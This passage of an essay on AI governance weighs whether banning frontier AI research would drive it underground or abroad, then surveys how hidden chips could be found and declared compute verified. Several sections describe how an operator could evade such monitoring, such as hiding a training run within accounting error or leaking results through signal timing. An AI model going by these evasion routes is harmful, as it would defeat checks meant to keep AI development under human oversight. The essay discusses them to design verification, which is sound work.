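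Much of this delay could disappear if AI is doing a large share of the research when a ban takes effect, as Scher expects. A hidden project now needs both chips and experts, whom the threat of prison can deter. Scher points out that once AI was good enough at research, the project would need only chips, and the threat would not deter a copied program. If AI agents multiplied the work of the surviving 5% by twenty, they would match the total effort of the whole field before the ban. They would still lack most of the chips for experiments, so their speed might not recover as fully. Scher's guess is therefore more plausible for a ban that begins before AI can do most of the research.

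The calculation also treats effort as a single pool, but underground research would be split among separate groups, most of which could not safely talk to one another.

### The case for driving it underground

Some people who fear advanced AI would welcome underground research. In their view, the danger comes from thousands of researchers who freely read, copy and improve on each other's work. A secret group cannot publish or learn from other secret groups, so it must make every discovery itself, without money from customers or investors.

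Isolation can slow research considerably even if nobody stops working. Suppose a takeoff requires ten breakthroughs, each dependent on the one before, and twenty equal groups would each take ten years on average to make the next one alone. If the groups share every discovery, the field makes a breakthrough about every six months and typically finishes in about five years. If they share nothing, each group has to make all ten breakthroughs itself, and the first group to finish typically takes about fifty years.

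With only two breakthroughs left, groups that share typically take about ten months, and isolated groups take nearly three years. With only one left, isolation makes no difference, because no group needs to learn from another. The isolation caused by a ban therefore delays progress much more if many discoveries are still needed when the ban begins, but nobody knows how many remain.

In practice, underground groups would start with existing research and have some contact with one another. Anything published before the ban would remain available, including the weights of open models. People would change groups, and some would post their findings anonymously. A single government project could also avoid most of the isolation of working in secret by putting hundreds of researchers in one building. The argument for driving research underground is strongest for scattered private groups, which were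 already the least likely to start a takeoff.

### Four earlier restrictions

Supporters of restriction have long pointed to technologies that people gave up. Bill McKibben cites China's abandonment of seafaring in the 1400s, Japan's of firearms in the 1600s, and more recent decisions against the pesticide DDT and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that China now has a navy, that Japan fought in the Second World War, and that DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, whereas human-level AI probably has none. They know of no general-purpose technology like AI that anyone has given up for good.

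These replies are stronger objections to a permanent ban than to a delay. Historians dispute how far Japan gave up guns, but if it did so for two centuries, that was a long delay. Four more recent cases give better evidence of how people respond when a restriction begins.

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could give bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from animal viruses. The moratorium was voluntary and had no inspectors, yet no violation is known. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

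The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments is the best example of a field pausing research without driving it underground, but conditions were unusually favourable. The leading researchers proposed the pause themselves, it lasted about seven months, and the field was small and had little commercial activity. Compliance became harder when more was at stake. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the authorities had not yet certified. AI resembles biotechnology in 1977 more than in 1974. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that rules may also fail if the developers who must follow them privately think fears about AI are overblown.

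The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying precedent. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then founded Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian developer of medicines and vaccines. According to Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, the entire weapons programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not learn the programme's scale until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

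So a government hid a very large project for about fifteen years, with its own money and a plausible civilian cover. A covert state AI project could have both, since the same data centre can serve legal and illegal purposes. But an AI agreement would presumably have inspectors, which the convention lacked. Unlike a pathogen programme, an AI project would also need huge clusters of specialised chips, which only a few companies make.

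The treaty did not drive responsible scientists into Biopreparat, either. The Soviet state already had a weapons programme and chose to expand it in secret. The economist James Miller, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy also cite, fears that most countries would do the same with AI because secret development would be so easy. But the United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, even though it could not be sure that other countries would end theirs.

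In 2018, a small team broke a different restriction, Chinese guidelines from 2003 that prohibited implanting gene-edited human embryos. Its leader, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui, had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos to try to make children resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born that year, and a third child followed. Several scientists abroad knew something of his plans but did not alert the public. The story came out in November 2018, when a journalist found the trial in a public register and He Jiankui then announced the births. A court found that his team had forged ethical review documents, and in December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan.

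He Jiankui's team used CRISPR, which other people had already developed, published and made cheap. The closest parallel in AI is a small group that removes the safeguards from a downloaded model, rather than one that tries to develop a better model. His case also shows how long colleagues can keep quiet about forbidden work, though he wanted fame as well as results, which gave him a reason to reveal the experiment eventually.

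### Bitcoin mining in China

China's ban on bitcoin mining is the closest of the four to AI in the amount of hardware and money involved. Miners use specialised computers to compete to add records to the bitcoin ledger, and the winners receive new bitcoins. The network's total computing speed is called its hashrate. The Chinese authorities ordered miners to close in the early summer of 2021, and in September they banned all cryptocurrency business.

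After China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, its measured hashrate fell to zero in July and August, then rose to 30.47 exahashes per second in September, according to the news site Forkast (2022). An exahash is a billion billion of the calculations that miners perform. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reported that this was 22.3% of the world total, second only to the United States with 27.7%. The figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), which concluded that covert mining had made China a major mining hub again. In January 2022, China still had 21.11% of the world's hashrate.

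Miners could hardly have built a fifth of the world's network in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought many had probably kept mining through the summer while hiding their location, so the reported figure of zero may have been wrong. They said miners avoided the authorities by using electricity from outside the public grid and spreading their machines over many small sites. The data are imperfect because they depend on where miners appear to connect from. An earlier release by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance drew on four groups of miners with about 37% of the network's computing power. But even if the January figure were much too high, there would still have been a lot of illegal mining.

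China had about 46% of the world's hashrate in April 2021, so roughly half of its former share survived the ban. This is far more than the 1% to 10% that Scher expects for AI research. Differences in the work probably explain part of the gap. A miner can work alone without rare skills, and the network pays in bitcoin automatically, wherever the machine is. Mining is also easy to split among small sites because the machines barely need to communicate. Training a leading model usually requires many chips with very fast connections between them, and selling access to the model attracts attention.

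Running a finished model or testing ideas on a few chips is much more like bitcoin mining, because small sites can work separately. A hidden AI industry might therefore keep much of its ability to run models and do small experiments but lose most of its ability to train large new ones. The bitcoin case also suggests that Scher's guess may be too low if the work is profitable and the penalties are mild.

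### Would hidden AI be more dangerous?

A slower group can still be worse than a fast one if it is more reckless. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, a 2001 published exchange, the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos argued that the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology matches the ratio of good to evil people who use it, which he thought stays fairly constant. A ban could change that ratio by removing the people who obey it, though how much this matters depends on who remains.

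Established AI companies have known offices, investors and staff, so most would probably comply. They could still earn money from existing models, which would give them something to lose if they cheated. Academics who defied the restrictions would lose nearly everything that makes fast research possible, because they could not legally raise money, advertise for staff or present their results, and every new recruit might report them.

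A government would lose much less. It can pay from a secret budget, offer its scientists legal protection and build its own clusters. Its leaders might be careful, because they too would suffer from an AI that nobody could control, but they would face no outside criticism and might rush to beat rivals. A ban that stopped all company and academic research but left one large state project could cut total effort by 97% without shrinking the most dangerous remaining project.

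Belrose worries most about the loss of safety research. She argues that researchers learn to make AI safe by trying methods on strong models and correcting their mistakes. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had no such model to study and produced mostly theory, which she considers largely a failure. As an example of progress, she cites training models with human ratings of their answers, which made them both more helpful and less harmful. If the same discovery improves safety and ability, officials will find it hard to permit safety research without also permitting research that makes models more capable, and getting their approval might slow safety research.

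This objection is serious, but weaker than it was in 2023. Belrose imagined researchers stuck with models like GPT-4. A ban starting now would leave them with much more capable models, which they still do not fully understand. A law could also restrict the training of stronger models but still let people study existing ones. But if the most important safety problems appear only in stronger models, even years of extra study might not solve them.

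A ban would end most of the research that is now visible, and the public would see less of the research that continued. Competition also leads companies to keep research secret without a ban, as with OpenAI's silence about GPT-4 and Anthropic's redactions.

Kurzweil and More also worried that restrictions would leave responsible people without the knowledge to defend themselves. Kurzweil's example was the computer virus. Defences improved as viruses did, and he estimated the damage at well under a tenth of 1% of the benefit people got from computers. The comparison may not help much with a hard takeoff, because defenders might have only months to respond to something far more capable than a virus. It still gives cautious developers a reason to stay ahead, if they can do so without starting a takeoff themselves. McGinnis wanted the government to fund safe AI for a similar reason.

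A ban could delay a takeoff but leave it to a more reckless group. Suppose the open field would cause a takeoff in three years, with a 20% chance of disaster, while under a ban a hidden group would cause one in thirteen years, with a 60% chance of disaster. The ban would then triple the chance of disaster, unless people used the ten extra years to find and stop the group or otherwise remove the danger. If they succeed with probability q, the chance of disaster under the ban is 0.6 × (1 − q), which is below 20% if q is more than two thirds. If the hidden group were no more reckless than the open field, any q above zero would make the ban safer.

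These numbers are all invented, but they help clarify the disagreement. The character of the remaining developers matters, as Merkle says, but it isn't the only thing that matters, because a long delay helps people who have a good use for the time.

### Moving abroad

Moving AI research abroad has very different effects from driving it underground, though writers often treat relocation as another way of going underground. Hughes, for example, argued that outlawing a technology only makes it move to other countries. A laboratory that moves to a country where its work is legal can keep its investors, publish its results, recruit openly and buy large computing clusters. It is easy to find, but the country that imposed the ban has no authority over it.

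Relocation can preserve far more research than hiding does. Suppose a country with 60% of the world's AI research bans it. Half of that research moves abroad, 5% of it continues in hiding, and the rest stops. The world keeps 73% of its original effort, made up of the 40% that was already abroad, the 30% that moved and the 3% in hiding. Progress would run at 73% of its old speed if speed is proportional to effort, and at 85% if speed grows with the square root of effort. If rival governments respond by spending more, as Belrose expects, there may be no slowdown.

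After China banned bitcoin mining, some mining continued there covertly, while mining grew in other countries. The American share of the hashrate rose from about 17% in April 2021 to 37.84% in January 2022. A shutdown of all Chinese machines would alone have raised the American share to about 31%. But the network's total hashrate had also recovered by January, so miners outside China must have installed many new or relocated machines. Kazakhstan, which had cheap coal power, also gained many miners, until electricity shortages forced it to cut some of them off.

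AI researchers could move more easily than mining machines, and some would need only a new employer and an internet connection. AI chips are harder to move in large numbers, and a country that wanted to attract laboratories would need data centres and electricity to run the chips. Few countries could soon host as much computing as the United States or China, so an agreement that included both would limit relocation much more than a ban in either one alone.

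More countries would have to join the ban to stop research from relocating, and the countries already in it would need better detection to stop hidden research. Stopping Belrose's illegal laboratory, with its staff in one country and its rented chips in another, would require both. Police in the first country might find only a few people with laptops, while the chips ran legally in a country that had no reason to report them.

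## Can hidden computing facilities be found?

The sceptics also hold that no authority could find every group working on AI. Advocates of compute governance reply that it may not have to. Training an advanced model takes a large number of specialised chips, and these are much easier to find than people or ideas because somebody has to make, sell, ship and plug in each one, whereas a researcher can send an algorithm abroad in seconds.

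AI chips are also easy to tell apart from other chips. An H100 costs around $30,000 and needs the power and cooling of a data centre, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI chips are typically tens to thousands of times faster at AI work than an ordinary processor. Controls on them would hardly affect people who buy laptops and phones.

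### Where the chips come from

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Each machine is about the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the processors that do the calculations. Most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, and Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run it. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into a finished chip. After testing, the chips go into servers and then to data centres.

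Inspectors could compare counts from several of these stages. If the memory makers shipped enough memory for 100,000 chips and the packaging plants reported 95,000, someone would have to account for the other 5,000, perhaps by showing inspectors the defective parts. Scher and colleagues want to track each chip from manufacture until it is running in a declared data centre, and to stop production at any plant where this is impossible.

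China has an emerging chip supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese plants too. A secret factory is less of a worry for now. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider one infeasible because of the size and complexity of a plant that could make leading AI chips.

### A draft agreement

The full draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, to be led by the United States and China, is a good test case. It would require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 FLOP, ban those above 10^24, and limit unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents. It would also cap further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP, because nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded.

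Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are linked by very fast connections, or work together on the same job. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, register them and gather them into declared sites. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, and their owners could keep running existing models while inspectors checked what the chips were doing. Owners of small clusters would have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

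The limit of 16 chips is a compromise. An unregistered group with that many could easily cross the lower training threshold, but crossing the upper one would be impractical. Very few hobbyists own that many chips, and a lower limit would be even harder to enforce.

The treaty's 120-day deadline looks too short even by the timeline in its own appendix. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. But they expect the search for clusters between 16 and 100 to last into the second year.

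### Three tasks for an authority

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding undeclared existing chips. They expect the first two to remain manageable even if an authority has to control ever smaller clusters. As a last resort, inspectors could cut the power to a monitored site, and governments could halt chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because a smaller site gives weaker signs of its presence and resembles many more ordinary buildings.

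The better the authority tracks new chips, the easier the search is. If every new chip reaches a monitored site, inspectors only have to find the chips that existed when the agreement began, and a hidden project cannot replace its chips when they break. If new chips keep reaching unmonitored sites, inspectors have to keep searching for them.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether enforcement is technically possible. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's police work. They also leave out consumer gaming chips. If Byrnes is right that one such chip could train a human-level AI, an authority could carry out all three tasks perfectly and still fail to detect that AI.

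### Who owns the chips and where they are

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* shows that these figures are in H100-equivalents, so a newer chip can count as several. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies and 3.4 million to smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

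Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. An authority could therefore learn about most of the world's AI chips by questioning these five American companies.

But these figures come from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, not from counting serial numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip sellers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers for somebody else. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, since American companies often build data centres abroad.

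Epoch AI has also tried to find the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten put the share it had located at 15%, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a newer figure of 46% as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. In one case, its researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings there because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

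A research group located computing facilities mostly from public sources, concentrating on large sites in the United States. A government that can demand sales records and direct its own spy satellites should do much better. However, most owners were not hiding these sites, and many had announced them.

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. It estimates that the United States and China could together track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about the group's proposed agreement. Most chips are in giant data centres, and customer records could lead inspectors to most of the others. Even if the estimate is right, the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 of 20 million H100-equivalents.

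### Heat and power

A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and the heat has to leave the building. An H100 and its supporting equipment draw about one kilowatt, so a site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts, day and night.

A site of that size usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, though the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a fairly small building is therefore suspicious.

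Epoch AI also looks for rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. Satellite images can show whether a site is in use. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* describes a data centre in Virginia with about 88,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers judged that one of its buildings was operating because coloured smears in the image showed that the fans on its cooling towers were turning.

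A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no cooling towers. It usually has an air-cooled chiller instead, a long metal box on the roof or beside the building, of the same kind used by hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre container, cooled by units much like the air conditioning on 43% of American commercial buildings.

The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's account of cooling with Scher and colleagues' training times and schedule for registering clusters. The training times are based on chips that use 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's speed, and run at half their theoretical maximum speed.

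| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Usual cooling equipment | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | Very large cooling plant | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | Day 10 |
| 100 | 100 kW | 4 months | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Day 100 |
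| 16 | 16 kW | 2 years | Nothing distinctive | Year 2 |

Electricity records have the same problem. A power company can easily spot a constant load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines have constant loads too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. Scher and colleagues propose sending inspectors to every site with unusually high consumption, including all the aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre.

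Inspecting a few thousand large sites is practical. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, though this count probably misses some in China. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 100 kilowatts, and millions of other businesses use about as much electricity as a site with 100 H100s, so inspectors could not visit them all.

### How good is the 10-megawatt limit?

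The claim that satellites can find sites above 10 megawatts is based mainly on a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images as data centres or not. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none below that size.

But the sample contained only four data centres below the limit, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Since none fell between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also weak evidence that it always fails on small sites. A program that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

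A search also has to avoid too many false alarms. Suppose an authority scans a million buildings for ten hidden data centres, using a program that finds all ten but also flags 1% of the ordinary buildings. The program would flag about 10,000 buildings, nearly all of them ordinary. If inspectors then used electricity records to rule out 99% of the ordinary ones, about 110 would remain, which they could visit in a few weeks. Combining two independent methods can therefore help a great deal, even if neither is good enough alone.

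Some large data centres lack obvious outdoor cooling fans, the most useful sign of such a site. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has none, though it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

The detection limit is also measured in electric power, and newer chips do more calculations with the same power. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a Google site in Nebraska has about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch AI expects it to have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts by late 2028. A 10-megawatt site would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents at the current ratio and about 23,000 at the 2028 ratio. Even if satellites could still find every 10-megawatt site in 2028, the smaller sites they missed could therefore have much more computing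 power than those they miss now.

### People and paperwork

To find smaller sites, authorities would have to rely more on records and informants. Scher and colleagues propose requiring owners to declare their clusters, then checking the declarations against several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies. Investigators could also interview the people who build data centres and maintain their cooling systems. Police could pose as buyers or sellers to catch illegal traders. Most of these methods work best for a government searching its own territory.

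Large projects are more exposed to whistleblowers because more people know about them. If each person who knows about a hidden site independently has a 0.5% chance per year of reporting it, the chance that somebody reports it within a year is about 10% when 20 people know and over 99% when 1,000 do.

Real secrets can last much longer than this suggests. At the same rate, the 60,000 people in the Soviet biological weapons programme would have produced about 300 informants a year, yet about fifteen years passed before a defector revealed its scale to Western governments. Most of the programme's workers probably knew little about it as a whole, and they had good reason to fear the Soviet state. Scher and colleagues expect more whistleblowers under an AI agreement, because countries would probably sign one only if fear of advanced AI were widespread. That seems plausible for a company's employees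 in a democracy, but much less so for carefully chosen staff at a military site.

### Smuggled chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that between 100,000 and one million H100s had probably entered China illegally. Epoch AI's figure of 1.1 million H100-equivalents for Chinese companies leaves out smuggled chips, so the true total could be almost twice as high. The wide range in the smuggling estimate suggests that accounting for every chip would be difficult.

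Smuggling shows that chips can be diverted between the factory and the data centre. It is weaker evidence that somebody could hide a working data centre from inspectors, because Chinese buyers only had to get around American export controls and could install the chips openly once they arrived. Smugglers also did not face a system that tracked every chip from the factory.

CNAS (2026), an American think tank, recommends location verification, which would let a seller or government check where a chip is, and stronger controls on high-bandwidth memory. Both would work better for future chips than for those already sold. Scher and colleagues point out that current chips would need new firmware to report their location, that owners could refuse to install it, and that a determined state could probably defeat the location check even if it were installed.

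### What could stay hidden

All of these estimates get worse if somebody deliberately hides a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think an authority could not then rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They put a rough ceiling on a single hidden cluster at about one million H100-equivalents, the total that nobody can account for. They stress that the effects of concealment are very uncertain, and the best evidence about what intelligence agencies can detect is secret.

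A government has a much better chance of hiding a site than a private group. It can keep foreign aircraft out of its airspace, withhold electricity records and tell its own police not to look. Foreign satellites may still spot a suspicious site, but inspectors would need the government's permission to visit it. A private group in a country that enforces the agreement has none of these protections. It would also have to spend about $30 million on 1,000 H100s without any of the sellers, builders or technicians reporting it.

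The AI Futures Project, quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before an agreement could secretly obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the United States would detect the project later. This exceeds Koopmanschap and Barten's ceiling because it assumes a much larger world stock, which would have to be above 100 million H100-equivalents for 1.5 million to fall within the range. The estimate also depends on the year's head start, since a state would have less opportunity to set chips aside if governments began tracking them before negotiating an agreement.

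On present evidence, a private group could probably hide a few hundred H100-equivalents, and perhaps 1,000. A state could probably hide 10,000 and might manage 100,000, about 0.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

All of these are far above the draft agreement's limit of 16 chips. Satellites can reliably find only sites at least 600 or so times larger than that, so authorities would have to enforce the limit almost entirely through sales records, declarations and police work. They would miss some small clusters, but a cluster of 20 or 30 chips would need a year or more to reach 10^24 FLOP. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could do so in 12 days. One with 10,000 could reach 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest known training runs, in about four months.

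Some other proposals set limits closer to what inspectors can find. Koopmanschap and Barten list one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues that would require a licence for clusters faster than about 100 H100s and ban those faster than about 10,000. Anthony Aguirre would set both limits ten times higher. An authority could enforce these bans with much more confidence. However, both proposals would allow licensed training runs of up to 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the maximum in Scher and colleagues' draft.

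## Can research be monitored in known laboratories and among private researchers?

A register of chips shows where they are but not what they are used for. The same data centre can run a model for customers in the morning and train a stronger one in the afternoon, and it looks no different from outside.

Monitoring the companies that could train a leading model is a much smaller task than monitoring everyone who might have a useful idea, a difference the sceptics overlook when they claim that nobody can monitor every group. The United Nations (2025) points out that only a few companies have the necessary computing power. Placing fifty inspectors at each of twenty developers would take a thousand people. If the world has 30 million software engineers, assigning one official to every hundred of them would take 300,000 officials, who would still miss people outside the profession, such as a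 physics student with a clever algorithm.

### Checking what declared chips do

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the checking of a known developer into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that the developer's chips did the work it declared, and that it did no undeclared work, either on the chips they know about or in a hidden data centre.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to do the first part between rival states. Suppose China says that a data centre only runs existing models for customers, and the United States wants proof. China will not hand over its models or its customers' data, and neither side trusts the other's chips. The check would go like this:

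1. Devices called network taps copy the data that passes between the servers.
2. The taps turn each record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. Nobody can work out the record from the hash. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the owner keeps the records.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the records behind them.
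4. Computers in a sealed room, with no connection to the outside, compare the records with the hashes and run the same work again.
5. The inspectors receive only an answer in a form that both sides agreed beforehand, such as whether the work used an approved model.

Inspectors can rely on a small sample because the owner cannot rewrite a record after handing over its hash and does not know which records they will choose. Suppose a data centre runs a million jobs a month and inspectors rerun 1% of them. If 100 of the records are false, the inspectors have a 63% chance of picking at least one, and if 1,000 are false, they are almost certain to.

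Cankaya argues that this favours the inspectors, because a state that wants to cheat without leaving the agreement has to stay hidden every time. But a mismatch does not prove cheating. A stray cosmic ray can flip a bit in a chip's memory, and Baker and colleagues note that AI models also don't always give exactly the same output twice. Inspections would deter nobody if a cheat could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but treating every malfunction as cheating would make the agreement collapse. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance how they would investigate one.

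The taps record only the work that passes through them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, which inspectors can use to look for other work. They add up the chip-hours in the verified records and check whether the remaining hours would be enough for a forbidden training run. Power meters can provide a separate estimate of how hard the chips worked.

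How well this works depends on the margin of error. Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Running at half their theoretical speed with 8-bit numbers, they would need about 280,000 chip-hours, or 4% of the month's total, to reach the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. If the records account for 97% of the month's chip-hours, the remaining 3% is too little for the run. But the same run takes only 0.3% of a year's chip-hours, so an operator could hide it within the margin of error by spreading it over twelve months. A run a hundred times larger would be much easier to catch because it would need about a third of the year's chip-hours.

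Scher and Thiergart also suggest a cruder method that would not require inspectors to see code. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text for customers but not the far larger amounts of data that chips exchange during training. A single group of 128 H100s could still reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months, so this method would suit a higher ceiling than the draft agreement's.

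Monitoring AI research is harder than inspecting a nuclear plant. Inspectors can test whether uranium is too highly enriched for a power station, but computations leave no physical traces, as AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out. An inspector who visits twice a year and counts the chips would learn very little about how they were used between visits.

### Devices or inspectors

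The engineering for this kind of monitoring is at an early stage. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, TIME, August 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on it. Amodo, one of the companies involved, is building a pilot that combines network taps with reruns of work on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the start-up Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team is trying to defeat the equipment and publishes its results, including the failures.

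*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes another design, which would stop a data centre's operator from smuggling out results through the monitored cables, for instance by hiding a message in the exact timing of the signals. A small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

A rack holds a few dozen chips, while a large data centre holds tens or hundreds of thousands. Nobody has yet shown that the whole system works at that scale against a state trying to fool it, and such a state could practise its attacks on a copy of the equipment at home. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of development. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded more hopefully that inspectors could verify many agreements without speculative advances, though some would need major investment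 in equipment. Baker and colleagues think that all six of their approaches could eventually work, but that states could probably evade the three that rely on chips, taps and sensors until engineers solve a long list of problems. The other three, which are whistleblowers, interviews and spying, could start much sooner.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China send human inspectors into each other's laboratories instead of using the devices. The inspectors could walk around, question employees, and read the companies' messages, code and experiment logs, but not change anything. According to the article, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so much of the monitoring system exists. Inspectors could enforce detailed rules, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work on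 research without supervision.

These inspections would expose nearly all of a laboratory's secrets to its main foreign rival. According to the article, states can steal most of those secrets anyway, through hacking, bribery or employees who change jobs. That is probably true of many secrets, but a thief gets them late and incompletely, whereas an inspector could read about a new training method the day somebody invented it. If the inspector's own government had a covert project, inspections would speed it up. The proposal is therefore safest when both sides are also confident that neither has many hidden chips.

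Domestic inspectors would avoid most of that problem. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were a voluntary, temporary version of such inspection, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked all AI companies to let outside evaluators work on site, as McKay (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*.

### Audited compute reports

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project proposes a simpler first step in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026). AI companies would regularly report how they divide their compute between research that makes AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. Independent auditors, ideally with government support, would have to verify that the chips they can see are doing what the company says, and that the company has no other chips.

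Lifland argues that nearly every plan for pacing AI, short of switching the chips off, needs such audits. Even rules that aren't about compute depend on them. If a law made a company wait three months before using a new model for its own research, auditors couldn't confirm that it was waiting without knowing that none of its machines was running the model. They would also have to check that the company wasn't getting the same help another way, such as by having a model it had released to customers do research and then secretly bringing the results back in.

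The reports would also give outside economists some of the missing figures they need to estimate how much AI is speeding up its own development. If a company moved half the chips that serve its customers to automated research, the change would be easy to notice.

The weakest part of monitoring compute is its reliance on how companies label their research. Suppose a rule limits capability research to 10% of a company's compute. A company uses its full 10% and classifies another 5% as safety research, although that work mainly makes models more capable. It would exceed the limit by half, even if auditors could account for every chip. Honest researchers could also disagree about the label, since some discoveries improve both safety and capability. Auditors would need to examine individual projects as well as compute totals.

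Cankaya thinks aggregate figures, such as the split between training and inference, would not be enough to catch a hostile state, and wants evidence of each separate computation. Lifland's proposal is easier because it starts with companies, and courts can punish managers who lie to auditors. It seems much more likely than Cankaya's to be in place within a year.

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed its message. Fortune (2026) reported that the laboratories want neutral, government-backed verification because a company that slowed down alone could fall behind less cautious competitors.

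### What the law requires

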